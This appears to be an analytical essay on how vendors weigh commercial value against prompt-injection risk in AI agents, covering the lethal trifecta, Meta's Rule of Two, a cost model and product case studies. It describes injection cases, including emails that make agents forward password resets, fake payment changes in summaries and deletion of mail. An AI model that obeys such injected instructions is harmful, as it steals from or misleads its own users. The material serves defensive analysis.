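# How commercial value decides which risky AI agent capabilities get restricted

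## AI agents, their permissions and the attack that makes some of them dangerous

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task, such as reading mail, browsing the web or running code. The model itself only takes in and produces text. Tools are ordinary software functions that connect it to something outside the conversation, such as a mailbox, a folder of files or an airline's booking page. The result of each call is added to the model's input, and the model chooses the next step until the task ends. Companies sell agents mainly for what they can access and do, and an attacker who gains influence over an agent can use that same access. Vendors therefore have to decide which of an agent's powers to limit, and the commercial value of each power strongly influences their decision.

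The word "agent" was used loosely until recently. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. A few weeks later, press material from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still used the vaguer "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's definition describes what a buyer hopes for, but Willison's is more useful for security because it names the tools, which do the damage when something goes wrong.

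*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, sorts AI agents' tools into two groups. Retrieval tools collect information, for example by searching the web or opening a file. Execution tools change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. An agent that updates a document uses both, since it reads the old text and then overwrites it. Where an agent works also matters. An agent in a web browser reads pages that anyone could have written, while a coding agent works among a programmer's own files and can run programs there.

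### What the product permits and what the model can do

The same model can power both a harmless product and a dangerous one. Suppose a model can write a persuasive letter to a bank. In a chat window, the letter stays on the screen unless a person copies it elsewhere. In a product that can also open the user's mailbox and send email, the agent can send the letter to the bank itself. Writing the letter is a model ability, which is something the underlying model can do. Access to the mailbox and the power to send email are capabilities, which are things a product lets its agent reach or do.

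Much writing on AI safety uses "capability" to mean a model's skill, which is easy to confuse with capability in the product sense. In a report for the safety research group Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) separate a model's intrinsic factors (its skills and tendencies) from its affordances (the resources and openings it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with them). A capability in the product sense is roughly an affordance plus the permission to use it. Stix and colleagues concentrate on affordances and permissions because researchers still understand too little about how intrinsic factors lead to a loss of control. For each affordance, they would have a company first ask whether the intended task needs it. This is a commercial question as well as an engineering one, because the vendor chooses the intended task with customers in mind.

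Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions, each running from rigid to flexible. A plain chatbot, at the rigid end, reads no outside data, holds nothing sensitive and only answers. An agent at the flexible end reads arbitrary web pages and private files, changes things in the world, remembers from one session to the next and uses tools its developer didn't choose. Each step toward flexibility makes an agent more useful but also gives an attacker more to exploit. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Google security staff Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) likewise call it a "fundamental tension" that the autonomy and power that make an agent useful also raise its risk.

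### Prompt injection

An AI assistant whose owner asks for an inbox summary every morning has to read each new message, including those from strangers. Suppose a stranger's email contains instructions for the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset emails to an outside address. If the assistant treats this text as a request, it will forward them. The owner will still get the summary and may not notice anything wrong.

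This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. Willison coined the term in 2022, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a case much like this one. People often confuse prompt injection, where the user is the victim, with jailbreaking, where the user tries to talk a model out of its own rules. Willison complains that developers who mix up the two dismiss prompt injection as chatbots saying embarrassing things.

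Attackers have started to use prompt injection in ordinary email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda described in October 2026. Each email carried a conventional lure for the human reader and concealed text that could lead an AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The finding shows that attackers think the method is worth trying, but not how often it succeeds.

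David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, uses an older attack to explain why developers can't simply tell a model which text to obey. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the site's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text, whatever it contains.

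A language model has no such separate entrance. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all arrive as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates the hard boundary that the database has. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", borrowing the security term for a program that someone tricks into using authority they lack themselves. A further difficulty, Willison points out, is that following plain-language instructions is what makes these models useful.

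Vendors say much the same in public. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed the new defences and then called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). Nine months and several generations of models later, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traced all four attacks to one flaw. The attacks show that better models had not eliminated the weakness by July 2026, though researchers' demonstrations are a poor guide to how much money or data people are losing.

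### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction can do little harm if the agent has no data worth stealing and no way to send it out. In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that makes theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data, and send it to the attacker. Sending it requires an outbound channel, which is any route by which an agent can send data outside the system. Emails and web requests are obvious examples, but loading an image from an attacker's server also works, because the request for the image can carry data.

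All three capabilities are ordinary, and customers pay for each of them. Willison notes that access to private data is among the most common reasons to give a model tools. Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, told Nolan that a useful assistant needs "access to your data and your privileges", and that whoever tricks the assistant has in effect tricked its owner. Google Cloud, which sells agents to businesses, tells customers that agents are most useful with access to company data such as client information and financial reports, and that this access carries significant risk. An assistant that reads an inbox or browses the web is exposed to untrusted content, and it needs to be able to send messages to answer someone's mail.

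Nolan's example of what Atlas is for requires all three capabilities. Someone planning a trip can ask the browser to look for ideas, draw up an itinerary, and then book the flights and rooms. To look for ideas, the agent reads pages by unknown authors. To book, it needs the traveller's name, accounts and means of payment, and it has to submit those details to an outside website. Sometimes a single tool provides all three capabilities. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that could read public comments from anyone, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

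Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the particular route through which the data left. They generally let the products keep reading both private data and outside content. The reason may be commercial, since few customers would miss an image that no longer loads by itself. But closing one route is also the quickest repair, so the pattern fits a technical explanation as well.

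### Damaging actions that send nothing out

The trifecta describes data theft, which is only part of the danger. Díaz and colleagues distinguish "sensitive data disclosure" from "rogue actions", in which an agent uses its powers to do something harmful or unintended, such as deleting files, making purchases or transferring money. These actions don't require any secret to leave the system, so an attacker needs only a way to get instructions to the agent and a tool worth misusing. Meta later accounted for this in its Agents Rule of Two, which counts the ability to change things alongside the ability to communicate externally.

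One of Barracuda's examples, in Mascellino's report, requires even fewer permissions. An invoice email carried a hidden instruction telling the AI that summarised it to add a false priority item about a change in a supplier's payment details. The purpose was to persuade an employee to wire money to the attacker. The assistant does not have to send data or access a bank account. It only writes a summary, which is what the customer bought it for, and an employee who trusts the summary makes the payment. Closing every outbound channel would not have prevented this. Barracuda recommends, among other measures, that a human approve payments and changes to supplier details.

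Rogue actions also happen without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to email "Mike" about a project and picks the wrong Mike. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for companies, lists both accidents and injected instructions as causes. In either case, the more an agent is authorized to do, the more damage it can cause. For attacks, David C advises assuming the damage could be as bad as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

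### Product definition and residual risk

Even if nobody can cure prompt injection, a company can make losses rarer or smaller. Any measure that does so is a mitigation, such as a filter, a request for the user's approval or the removal of a capability. Residual risk is the expected loss that remains with mitigations in force, calculated by multiplying the chance of each kind of failure by the loss it would cause and adding the results. It can be large even when a defence sounds strong. Willison is justifiably scornful of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes twenty attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

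David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also passes on a design rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer: a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Applied strictly, the rule would let an email assistant summarise a stranger's message but not use the owner's authority to act on it. The assistant would be safer, but many buyers would say it was no longer the product they had paid for.

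Their reaction shows what belongs in the product definition, the set of capabilities a product must have for customers to regard it as the thing they are buying. A browsing agent has to open unfamiliar websites, and a coding agent has to run code. Each of these is a non-negotiable capability, which the vendor will not remove or restrict by default because it is a main reason customers buy the product. Other capabilities fall outside the definition. For example, customers would still regard a product as an email assistant if it stopped loading remote images.

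The thesis is that commercial value, more than the size of the danger, decides what vendors restrict. They give up risky capabilities that customers would hardly miss and keep the ones customers want most, even where those carry more of the risk. Safety work then goes to whatever is cheapest to limit, counting both lost sales and engineering time. The remaining risk is concentrated in the capabilities that vendors are unwilling to restrict, and some of it becomes security debt, which means known weaknesses that a company leaves unfixed.

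An informal version of the idea was already circulating in early 2026. In *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, Manheim (2026) discusses past "red lines", proposals for things that AI developers should never do or allow. Letting an AI system act independently online was once an obvious candidate. Manheim writes that the rule against agentic online access gave way to "agentic online access is the product", and the argument moved on to permissions, monitoring and incident response. He adds that users can switch off some of the mitigations. The post is a polemic about the failure of red lines in general, with a handful of examples. It explains why online access survived, but not why vendors limit one part of that access but not another.

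The thesis could turn out to be wrong. If vendors often withdrew capabilities that customers were paying for, without a law or a court forcing them to, the product definition would not be the barrier it appears to be. The thesis would also be in doubt if engineering difficulty alone predicted what vendors restrict, because the quick repairs in Willison's list might then have nothing to do with what customers value.

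## How a vendor chooses which capability to restrict

At the end of October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turned Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. It lists three properties that are dangerous in combination: (A) processing untrustworthy inputs, (B) having access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants unsupervised agents to have no more than two of these properties within a session. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve what the agent does, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

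The rule limits the number of properties but lets the developer choose which one to restrict. Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. Meta describes three ways to keep an injected instruction from making the assistant forward private messages. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, so that the attacker's text never reaches the model. It could work without any sensitive data, for instance in a test environment, leaving nothing to steal. Or it could write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Any of these would stop the attack, but the three products would be very different, and few customers would pay for an assistant that can't see their inbox. Meta advises developers to compare each design's friction and lost capabilities and pick the one that suits their users.

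### Three products that restrict different properties

Meta applies the rule to three more hypothetical agents. One is a travel assistant for the public, which has to search the web for current information and use the traveller's private details to book. Meta would therefore restrict what it can do and send. A person would confirm every reservation or payment, and the agent would open only web addresses from trusted sources. It could not open an address it had composed itself, because such an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

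A research browser needs both untrusted content and outside communication, because it fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary websites, then reads the results and changes its plan. Meta would instead restrict its access to private data, by running the browser in a sandbox (an isolated environment) where the user is not logged in to anything and by giving the agent little information about the user beyond the initial request.

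The remaining example is a coding agent for a company's own engineers, which has to access and change some live systems. Human approval would be a useful extra defence, but Meta notes that developers want to minimise human intervention so that the agent can work at scale. Meta would instead restrict what the agent reads, by filtering its data sources according to who wrote them.

In all three designs, the engineers start with the product's purpose and restrict the capability it can most easily do without. Sending data out, for example, is the most tightly controlled capability in the travel assistant but the main activity of the research browser. None of the three is a product on sale, so they are evidence only of how Meta's engineers think a sensible developer would reason. They also show that a capability can be restricted without being removed, since the travel assistant still makes bookings,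 though more slowly.

Willison wrote in September 2025 that outbound channels are generally the easiest leg of the trifecta to remove. He put it more strongly in June 2026, explaining that restricting them reduces the system's usefulness the least. By "easiest", then, he means least disruptive to the user as well as simplest to build. Meta's coding agent is an exception, because an agent that could not change anything would be useless to the engineers.

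Willison found a gap in the rule within days. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of "changing state", which the trifecta lacks, but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and state changes as safe, when an agent can do harm with those two alone. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can alter only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The rule also leaves out misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. Barracuda's invoice email, with its false payment notice, would fall into that class.

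Meta also concedes that "some highly sought-after use cases will be difficult to fit cleanly" into the rule, such as background processes, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It plans more research on automated overseers that could approve actions instead, and does not advise developers against building these products.

Meta took the name and form of its rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, high privilege, and an unsafe programming language such as C++, in which a mistake can corrupt the computer's memory. Almost everything a browser handles is untrustworthy input, so programmers have to use a safer language or reduce the privilege. But the developers sometimes accept the risk of memory bugs for speed. For example,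 the code that unpacks messages between parts of the browser stays in C++ because its performance is crucial.

Chromium's experience also suggests that a company can tolerate a safety rule that blocks features, at least while its engineers look for easier ways to comply. Its security team generally refuses new features that combine all three properties. In an account of its work on memory bugs, Chromium reports that the rule was preventing developers from shipping features, because starting a separate process to isolate untrusted data sometimes took too many resources. The team kept the rule and looked for less resource-intensive ways to satisfy it, such as safer languages.

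### The vendor's calculation

A simple cost model makes the reasoning explicit. Let M be the set of mitigations that a vendor adopts. Their cost, c(M), is the value the product loses plus the engineering needed to build and run them. L(M) is the yearly residual risk, counting losses to the vendor, its customers and third parties. The vendor's share of the loss is s. The vendor chooses the M that minimises

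c(M) + s·L(M)

while society as a whole would be best served by the M that minimises

c(M) + L(M).

If the vendor bears a share s of each loss, it adds a further mitigation only if the mitigation costs less than s times the loss it prevents. If s were 1, the vendor would make the same choice as society. If s were 0, it would adopt no mitigation that cost it anything. For values in between, the vendor will skip some mitigations that society would want, because they cost more than s times the loss they prevent but less than the full loss.

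In the model, a capability is non-negotiable if restricting it would cost the vendor more than s·L(0), where L(0) is the loss with no mitigations. The vendor stands to lose at most s·L(0), so it will leave such a capability unrestricted even if the restriction would work perfectly. A vendor may also reject a restriction that costs less than s·L(0), because it would prevent only part of the loss.

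A large enough loss will outweigh any commercial value, so whether value matters more than danger depends on their relative sizes. There are two reasons in the model to expect that it does. First, the vendor bears only a share, s, of the losses a capability causes, while lost sales count in full. If one capability causes 50 more in losses than another and s is 20%, the difference counts for only 10 in the vendor's decision. Second, completely removing any one of the trifecta's three capabilities prevents the same thefts, so the choice among them depends only on how much each removal costs the vendor.

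The cost c of restricting a capability includes both lost commercial value and engineering, but only the lost value supports the thesis that commercial value decides what gets restricted. Removing a capability usually takes little engineering, since the developer can delete a tool, so nearly all of the cost is lost value. Engineering becomes expensive when the vendor wants to block attacks and still keep most of the value, for instance by working out which recipients are safe. The best evidence will therefore come from capabilities that a vendor could easily switch off but leaves on.

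### An email agent in figures

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant like Email-Bot, and its failures cause an expected loss of $30 million a year. Data theft accounts for $20 million, and damaging actions, such as deleting mail, account for the other $10 million. The vendor expects to bear 20% of the total, or $6 million. These figures are invented, as are the costs of the four restrictions the vendor could impose. Limiting recipients and links costs $5 million and prevents 80% of the theft. The table generously assumes that each of the three harsher restrictions would prevent every loss.

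| Restriction | Cost | Loss that remains | Vendor's total (cost + 20% of loss) | Society's total (cost + loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Limit recipients and links | 5 | 14 | 7.8 | 19 |
| Read only known senders | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Block all sending | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Remove inbox access | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The vendor does best by restricting nothing. Reading mail from strangers, sending messages and using the inbox are non-negotiable, because restricting any of them costs far more than the 6 the vendor stands to lose. Society would do best with limits on recipients and links, which prevent 16 of loss at a cost of 5. But the vendor would save only 3.2 of that 16, less than the limits cost, so it will not make them the default, though it might offer them as a setting for cautious customers. The limits become profitable for the vendor once its share of the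 loss exceeds 5/16, or about 31%.

If the vendor adopts the limits, the remaining loss is 14, with 4 from theft and 10 from damaging actions. Damaging actions now account for 71% of the loss, up from 33%, though they are no more frequent. The vendor has little reason to go further, because preventing every damaging action would be worth only 2 a year to a vendor with a 20% share and about 3 to one with a 31% share. Blocking all sending on top of the limits would cost a further 45 and save society at most 14.

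Limiting the agent to messages from known senders is not worthwhile for society or the vendor, since it costs 40 to prevent a loss of 30. Keeping a risky capability can therefore be efficient, and a vendor that does so is not necessarily passing costs on to other people. *The Decision for Accidents* (1965), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, similarly starts from the observation that every modern society permits some activities that cause accidents because they are useful.

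Suppose attackers become more active and both kinds of loss rise in proportion, while the costs of the restrictions stay the same. Once the total loss passes about 47, the vendor voluntarily limits recipients and links. Above 75, society would be better off if the assistant read messages only from known senders, but the vendor, which still bears only 20% of the loss, would not make that change until the loss reached 375. Between those two points, the assistant can still read messages from unknown senders, and the vendor's cheap limits on sending may make the product look well defended.

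### Who should take the precautions

Computer scientists worked out part of this calculation long before AI agents were sold. An intruder in a computer network often has to exploit several weaknesses in sequence, and security analysts draw the possible sequences as an attack graph. In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (2003), Noel, Jajodia and colleagues used such a graph and the cost of each possible fix to compute the cheapest set of changes that would guarantee the safety of chosen resources. They looked for changes to the network's starting conditions instead of blocking exploits one at a time, which avoids paying for redundant fixes. For data theft by an agent, the attack graph is the trifecta, and the cheapest solution is to remove whichever part costs least to remove.

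Noel and colleagues required a guarantee of safety, whereas a vendor can accept a restriction that only reduces losses. They also did not need to consider who pays, because an organisation hardening its own network pays for the fixes and suffers much of the damage from an intrusion. An agent vendor pays for the fixes, but its customers may suffer most of the damage.

Lawyers have studied that situation for decades in accident law. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of an accident P multiplied by the resulting loss L, or B < PL (Pardolesi and Tassone, *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, 2008). A vendor acting only in its own interest multiplies the expected loss by s, so it takes the precaution only if B < s·PL. In the email example, the limits have a burden of 5 and prevent an expected loss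 of 16, so omitting them would be negligent by Hand's standard but profitable for the vendor.

Calabresi wanted judges to ask who was best placed to decide whether to prevent an accident, which is simpler than establishing whether someone should have prevented it. That party is the cheapest cost avoider, and making it pay for accidents gives it a reason to find the right precautions itself. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) describes the cheapest cost avoider as the party best able to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them and to act on the result.

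Pardolesi and Tassone illustrate the idea with a 2003 judgment from Venice. A schoolgirl was badly hurt when she fell against the glass wall of a gym during a lesson. The court held the school authorities liable, reasoning that they were in the best position to control the risk and invest in precautions. The girl could have avoided the risk only by staying out of the class, and the school began to install unbreakable glass only after the accident.

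Either Hand's rule or Calabresi's would change the email vendor's decision, if courts applied it perfectly. Under Calabresi's strict liability, the vendor pays for every loss, so its total would be 30 without the limits and 19 with them. Under Hand's negligence rule, it would pay the full 30 if it omitted the limits, and only their cost of 5 if it adopted them. Either way, the vendor would adopt the limits and let its agent keep reading mail from strangers. The remaining loss of 14 would fall on the vendor under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

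Who can most easily prevent harm from an agent depends on the precaution. A vendor can restrict links once for all its customers, while an ordinary user has no practical way to inspect how the agent handles them. But a company that deploys an agent knows better than the vendor which payments and records are sensitive. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI asks customers' security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. This division of labour is reasonable for customers with security teams but much harder to defend for individuals. When OpenAI left users of its Atlas browser to judge which sites were safe enough for an agent logged in to their accounts, Willison called such decisions "an unfair burden to place on almost any user".

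Bank fraud provides evidence that s, the share of the loss a company bears, matters. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* compared countries with different rules for disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because bearing more of the loss had made them spend on measures that worked. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of liability, but the difference is in the direction the model predicts.

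Users also respond to their own share of a loss. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian on attacks that hijack home computers to flood a website with traffic. Varian observed that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machine but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon.

A vendor can also try to reduce s, its share of the loss. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson argued that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. In the email example, contract terms that cut the vendor's share from 20% to 10% would save it 3 a year, almost as much as the 3.2 it would gain from limiting recipients and links, but would not prevent any loss.

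### Measurable work inside the company

So far the vendor has been a single decision-maker, but the people who build its safeguards have their own incentives. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide their attention among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. Similarly, a factory worker who earns a fixed sum per item may make more items of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

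Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employee finds effort equally burdensome on every task, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that the harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable ones should be. In some cases the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus, even when part of the work can be measured well. The employer can also use constraints instead of rewards, for example by limiting private business during working hours when the quality of an employee's main work is hard to assess.

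Security work on agents has a similar imbalance. A team can count how many test attacks a filter blocks, or show that a particular link no longer leaks data. It is far harder to measure the harm avoided by giving an agent fewer powers, or to spot a damaging action that looks like a legitimate one. If managers reward countable results, engineers will tend to work on outbound channels and attack benchmarks even when the larger losses come from elsewhere. This extrapolates from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of pay, and their paper does not discuss AI companies. But it suggests that safety work could become lopsided without anyone consciously deciding to protect revenue.

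The theory also suggests a remedy for companies that can't measure the harm their agents avoid. They could set a constraint, such as Meta's limit of two properties, so their engineers don't have to prove the value of each restriction separately.

### What the model leaves out

The model is too simple in using the same cost c for the vendor and for society. A vendor notices the sales it loses, but not all of the inconvenience to customers who stay. Most customers value a product at more than its price, and economists call the difference their surplus. In the email example, the limits on recipients and links bring society a net gain of 11. If they also reduce the remaining customers' surplus by more than 11, society would be better off without them. Using the same c for both therefore biases the model in favour of restrictions.

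Competition can make a vendor lose more from a restriction than society does. If a customer leaves for a rival that has no such restriction, the vendor loses the whole sale, while society loses very little because the customer still has an agent. The restriction also does little good in that case, because the risk moves with the customer. If every vendor adopted the restriction at once, each would lose fewer sales and more harm would be prevented.

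Anderson explains why the pressure can be especially strong in software. Products that become more valuable as more people use them tend to produce dominant firms, so vendors gain a lot by entering the market early, and it can be rational for them to ship a flawed product and fix it by the third version. Software platforms also have to attract outside developers, and he argues that mandatory security in Windows "would subtract value" by making those developers' work harder. Agent vendors that want other companies to build tools for their products may face the same trade-off.

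Buyers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, and Anderson illustrates the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will at first offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. A vendor that makes a safer agent has the same problem if customers notice the missing features but can't see the reduced risk.

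The risk to its reputation gives a vendor more reason to adopt restrictions. After a widely reported theft, a company could lose far more from departing customers than its legal share of the damage, which would raise the effective value of s, possibly above 1. But customers can only blame a product for losses they trace to it. When researchers publish a demonstration of data theft, everyone can see which product leaked the data, but a payment made because of a false summary may look like an employee's mistake. The vendor's share could therefore differ by type of loss. With a share of 35% for theft and 5% for damaging actions, the email vendor would gain 5.6 from the limits on recipients and links and adopt them. It would then have only 0.5 at stake in all the damaging actions together.

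The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows L, because the loss depends on attackers who may not have acted yet. A vendor can estimate the cost of a restriction quite well by trying it on some customers and counting how many complain or leave. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", and he expected something expensive to happen eventually (quoted in Willison). The lack of large thefts so far could mean that the risk is small, in which case vendors are right to restrict little, or that serious thieves have only just begun, in which case past losses are a poor basis for a forecast. In the email example, a vendor that puts the yearly loss at 30 leaves the limits off, and one that puts it at 50 turns them on, so two vendors with the same products and incentives could make opposite choices because they disagree about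 the threat.

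## What agent products kept and gave up, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched six agents for everyday tasks. Their launch posts, help pages and system cards (safety documents published with a model or product) described what each agent could access and what the companies had withheld. If the cost model is right, the companies restricted the capabilities that customers would miss least.

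Complaints, usage figures, and the changes a vendor makes when it replaces one product with another are better evidence than launch posts of what customers value. A vendor writes a launch post after choosing the agent's limits, and has no reason to advertise a task the agent can't do.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to Pro subscribers in the United States. The agent controlled its own browser on a remote computer by looking at screenshots, then clicking, scrolling and typing. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) lists repetitive web tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries as suggested uses, and names Instacart, DoorDash and Uber among its partners. These uses required Operator to open websites and place orders.

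OpenAI trained Operator to hand control to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs. It was also supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. On email and financial sites, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise. Operator declined banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as judging a job application. For most customers, these limits meant interruptions. Operator could still order groceries once the user had typed in a card number, but users had to move money between bank accounts themselves.

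In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also do lengthy research. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a virtual computer with two browsers and a terminal for running code, plus connectors that let the agent read from services such as Gmail and GitHub. The agent could download a file, process it with code and view the result. OpenAI suggested asking it to brief the user on upcoming client meetings, or to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra tools and larger audience made the overall risk higher than Operator's, even with new safeguards.

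OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes three limits on the agent, each of which the company said it might revisit. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory, which holds details from a user's earlier conversations, so that attackers could not use injected instructions to steal those details. It let the terminal fetch only images and certain datasets, such as official government ones. Watch mode paused the agent if the user stopped watching while the agent was signed in to an email or bank account.

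The restrictions inconvenienced users to different degrees. Without memory, users had to repeat their preferences. With a restricted terminal, the agent's code could not call most online services. Neither restriction would have stopped the agent from planning the breakfast. Watch mode was more of a nuisance because users had to supervise the agent, and people delegate tasks so that they can do something else. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it expected to keep adjusting how much user oversight it required, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

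Stronger resistance to attack does not explain why OpenAI gave its new agent a terminal and connectors. OpenAI tested how often the model ignored instructions planted in web pages. In the visual browser, it ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time, against 89% for the version of Operator built on OpenAI's o3 model. But it was slightly worse than Operator at resisting data theft. When the attacker wanted information already in the conversation, the new agent resisted in 78% of cases and Operator in 80%. When the agent would have had to fetch the information, the figures were 67% and 75%. The tests left out the filters and confirmation requests around the model, so the whole product may still have been better protected than Operator.

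### Two agents in the user's own browser

In August 2025, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an agent that worked inside the user's own browser, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, staff had used early versions to manage calendars, draft email replies and handle expense reports. Two days before the announcement, Willison had predicted that browser extensions of this kind could not be built safely, and he repeated the prediction in Willison (2025), *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Anthropic regarded them as "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers.

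The company kept the agent's access to users' inboxes and the open web. It blocked financial services, adult content and pirated material, and required users to confirm before the agent bought something, published something or shared personal data. An experimental autonomous mode removed many of these confirmations. Blocking financial services probably took little value away from a product meant for calendars and expense reports.

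Anthropic tried 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios, all in autonomous mode. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% with them. In one attack that worked before the new defences, Claude followed an email's instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene". Attacks still succeeded at the lower rate when the pilot began, so Anthropic admitted few users and warned them. This limits the total loss without removing the capabilities those users had come to try.

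OpenAI's Atlas browser followed that October, with a preview of an agent mode for paying users. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the user gives the agent a recipe, and it finds a grocery shop, fills the cart and orders the food. For work tasks, it reads a team's old documents and researches competitors. The agent could act on any site where the user was already signed in, unless the user chose a logged-out mode.

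According to OpenAI's release notes for *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It also had no access to other apps, the computer's files, ChatGPT's memories, saved passwords or autofill data. On sensitive sites such as banks, it paused to make sure the user was watching.

These limits applied only to the agent. Users could still download files, install extensions and use saved passwords, so the browser lost very little. OpenAI also closed several routes a malicious page might have used to plant a program on the computer or collect passwords. This result is close to what the cost model predicts.

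Memory fits less well with the idea that commercial value decides which capabilities get restricted. OpenAI advertised Atlas as a step toward an assistant that "understands your world", with memory built in, but then didn't let the Atlas agent use that memory. Customers presumably valued it, but the chat sidebar could still use it, so they lost less than it might seem.

Early complaints were about other things. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) compared agent mode to a first-time computer user learning to use a mouse, and said its main defence seemed to be the user's constant attention. *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (Ars Technica, 2026) recalled that the site's reporters had found that tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. Neither complained about the missing downloads or code, but this is weak evidence that users did not miss them, because people who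 needed an agent for their files would have looked elsewhere.

### Agents for files and finished work

Anthropic noticed that customers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, for tasks unrelated to programming, and in January 2026 it released Claude Cowork, a version for non-programmers. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes Claude sorting a downloads folder, turning screenshots into an expenses spreadsheet and drafting a report from scattered notes. File access, which OpenAI had denied to Atlas's agent three months earlier, was the main reason to use Cowork.

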